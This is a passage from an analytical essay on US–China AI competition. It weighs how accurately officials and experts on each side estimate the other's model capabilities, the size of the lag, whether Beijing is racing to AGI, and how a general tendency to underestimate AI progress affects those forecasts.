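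Officials can also misjudge Chinese AI because test results don't reach them. A former State Department official writes in Just Security, an online journal, that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. Washington's surprise in 2025 may therefore have come partly from a failure to share information.

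### What Chinese experts say about American AI

Chinese experts have also changed their minds quickly. In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese business publication Waves that people often spoke of a gap of one or two years, but the real gap was between originality and imitation. Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily in 2026 that China had trailed by two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough and now trailed by two to three months.

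Epoch AI's measurements suggest that both of Zhang's figures are wrong. The lag never exceeded fourteen months after the start of 2023, so he seems to have overestimated American AI in the earlier period. He now seems to underestimate American AI, because his present figure is shorter than any lag Epoch AI recorded up to the end of 2025 and about half of scaling01's estimate for Kimi K3 on the same index. If Chinese leaders have made the same errors, they may think they have closed a two-year gap when the gap they closed was several months.

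eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports more cautious views among Chinese executives in January of that year. Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and a founder of Zhipu, told China Daily that China still had to catch up in advanced chips and in the basic design of AI systems. Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a government research academy, thought Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker at difficult reasoning and at using tools.

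Like their American counterparts, these experts see a small gap in models and a large one in chips. But their statements are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. China Daily is an English-language state newspaper for foreign readers, and executives may stress American strength when they want government support or Chinese strength when they want investors. Chinese intelligence agencies may have better information about unreleased American models, but they do not publish it.

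### Is China racing to AGI?

The United States could measure the capabilities of Chinese models accurately and still misjudge what the Chinese government wants. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to AGI, and that American talk of a race could start one. In a 2026 paper, he and three colleagues described technology companies as power brokers in the supposed race. Rendall and colleagues cite that paper and likewise conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

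Much of the talk of a race comes from the United States. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues also quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, calling in August 2026 for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Companies like his gain an argument against regulation if politicians believe in a race.

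Chinese policy has emphasized using AI more than reaching AGI. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI by 2027 and 2030. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' interest in kinds of progress other than AGI partly to such policies and partly to the constraints on their industry. China's use of its chips is also evidence against a crash programme to build AGI. A government running one would probably gather its best chips in a few places, but Horinger, one of the largest known sites, has only about a tenth of the units of Huawei's best-selling advanced chip.

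The evidence against this view comes mostly from companies. Liang has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was only a beginning and the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Moonshot built a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, which is hard to explain as a cheap tool for factories. China may also have fewer large data centres because it lacks chips rather than ambition. A secret state programme would not appear in a published plan.

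Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is therefore stronger for the Chinese government than for Chinese companies. Some of the companies are plainly trying to build AGI, but nobody has produced good public evidence of a state programme to build it first. The $200 billion Chinese programme in RAND's exercise was fictional. An American official who treats the companies' ambitions as Beijing's plan overestimates the government's haste. In the RAND model of two countries choosing their pace, that belief leads a careful country to accelerate. But a government can change its plans, and Chinese companies could bring the country close to AGI even if Beijing never made it a national goal.

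### Do people who underestimate AI also underestimate rivals?

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI as a whole. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that the best model would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but one had solved 94 percent by September.

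This habit does not necessarily distort estimates of the lead, because the lead is the difference between the two countries. If an analyst expects American and Chinese models each to gain 10 points in a year and both gain 14, the predicted gap in points is still correct. But the analyst will overestimate how long Chinese models need to reach today's American level. If they are 8 points behind, they would need almost ten months at the expected speed but only about seven at the actual speed.

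This habit of underestimating progress matters more for forecasts of when a rival will reach a fixed milestone, such as the ability to disable a power grid. An analyst who expects all AI to improve more slowly than it does will also expect the rival to reach the milestone later than it does. Todd's results therefore give some reason to think that governments expect a rival to gain dangerous capabilities later than it will, even when they judge its lag correctly. Officials who rely on company leaders may make the opposite mistake, since those leaders were the only group that expected slightly too much progress.

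Todd scored forecasts of AI in general, not forecasts of a rival. No public record would let anyone check American estimates of Chinese AI the way Wohlstetter checked American estimates of Soviet missiles. CAISI has published only a few evaluations, which measure existing models and do not predict later ones. American intelligence agencies have not released a series of dated forecasts, and no such series of Chinese estimates of American AI is public. The record for computing power is just as limited. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* can only express hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate.

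A few outsiders have made testable predictions. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese company will overtake the Americans on a major ranking. Kimi K3 did so for web-page design, but came third on the broader Artificial Analysis index. By scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models will take the lead on that index in late 2027 but never catch up on Epoch AI's, so whether the prediction proves right could depend on which index is used. A clearer test is scaling01's forecast that a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index between late December 2026 and mid-June 2027. The forecast will have underestimated China if a model does so earlier, and overestimated China if none has by mid-June.
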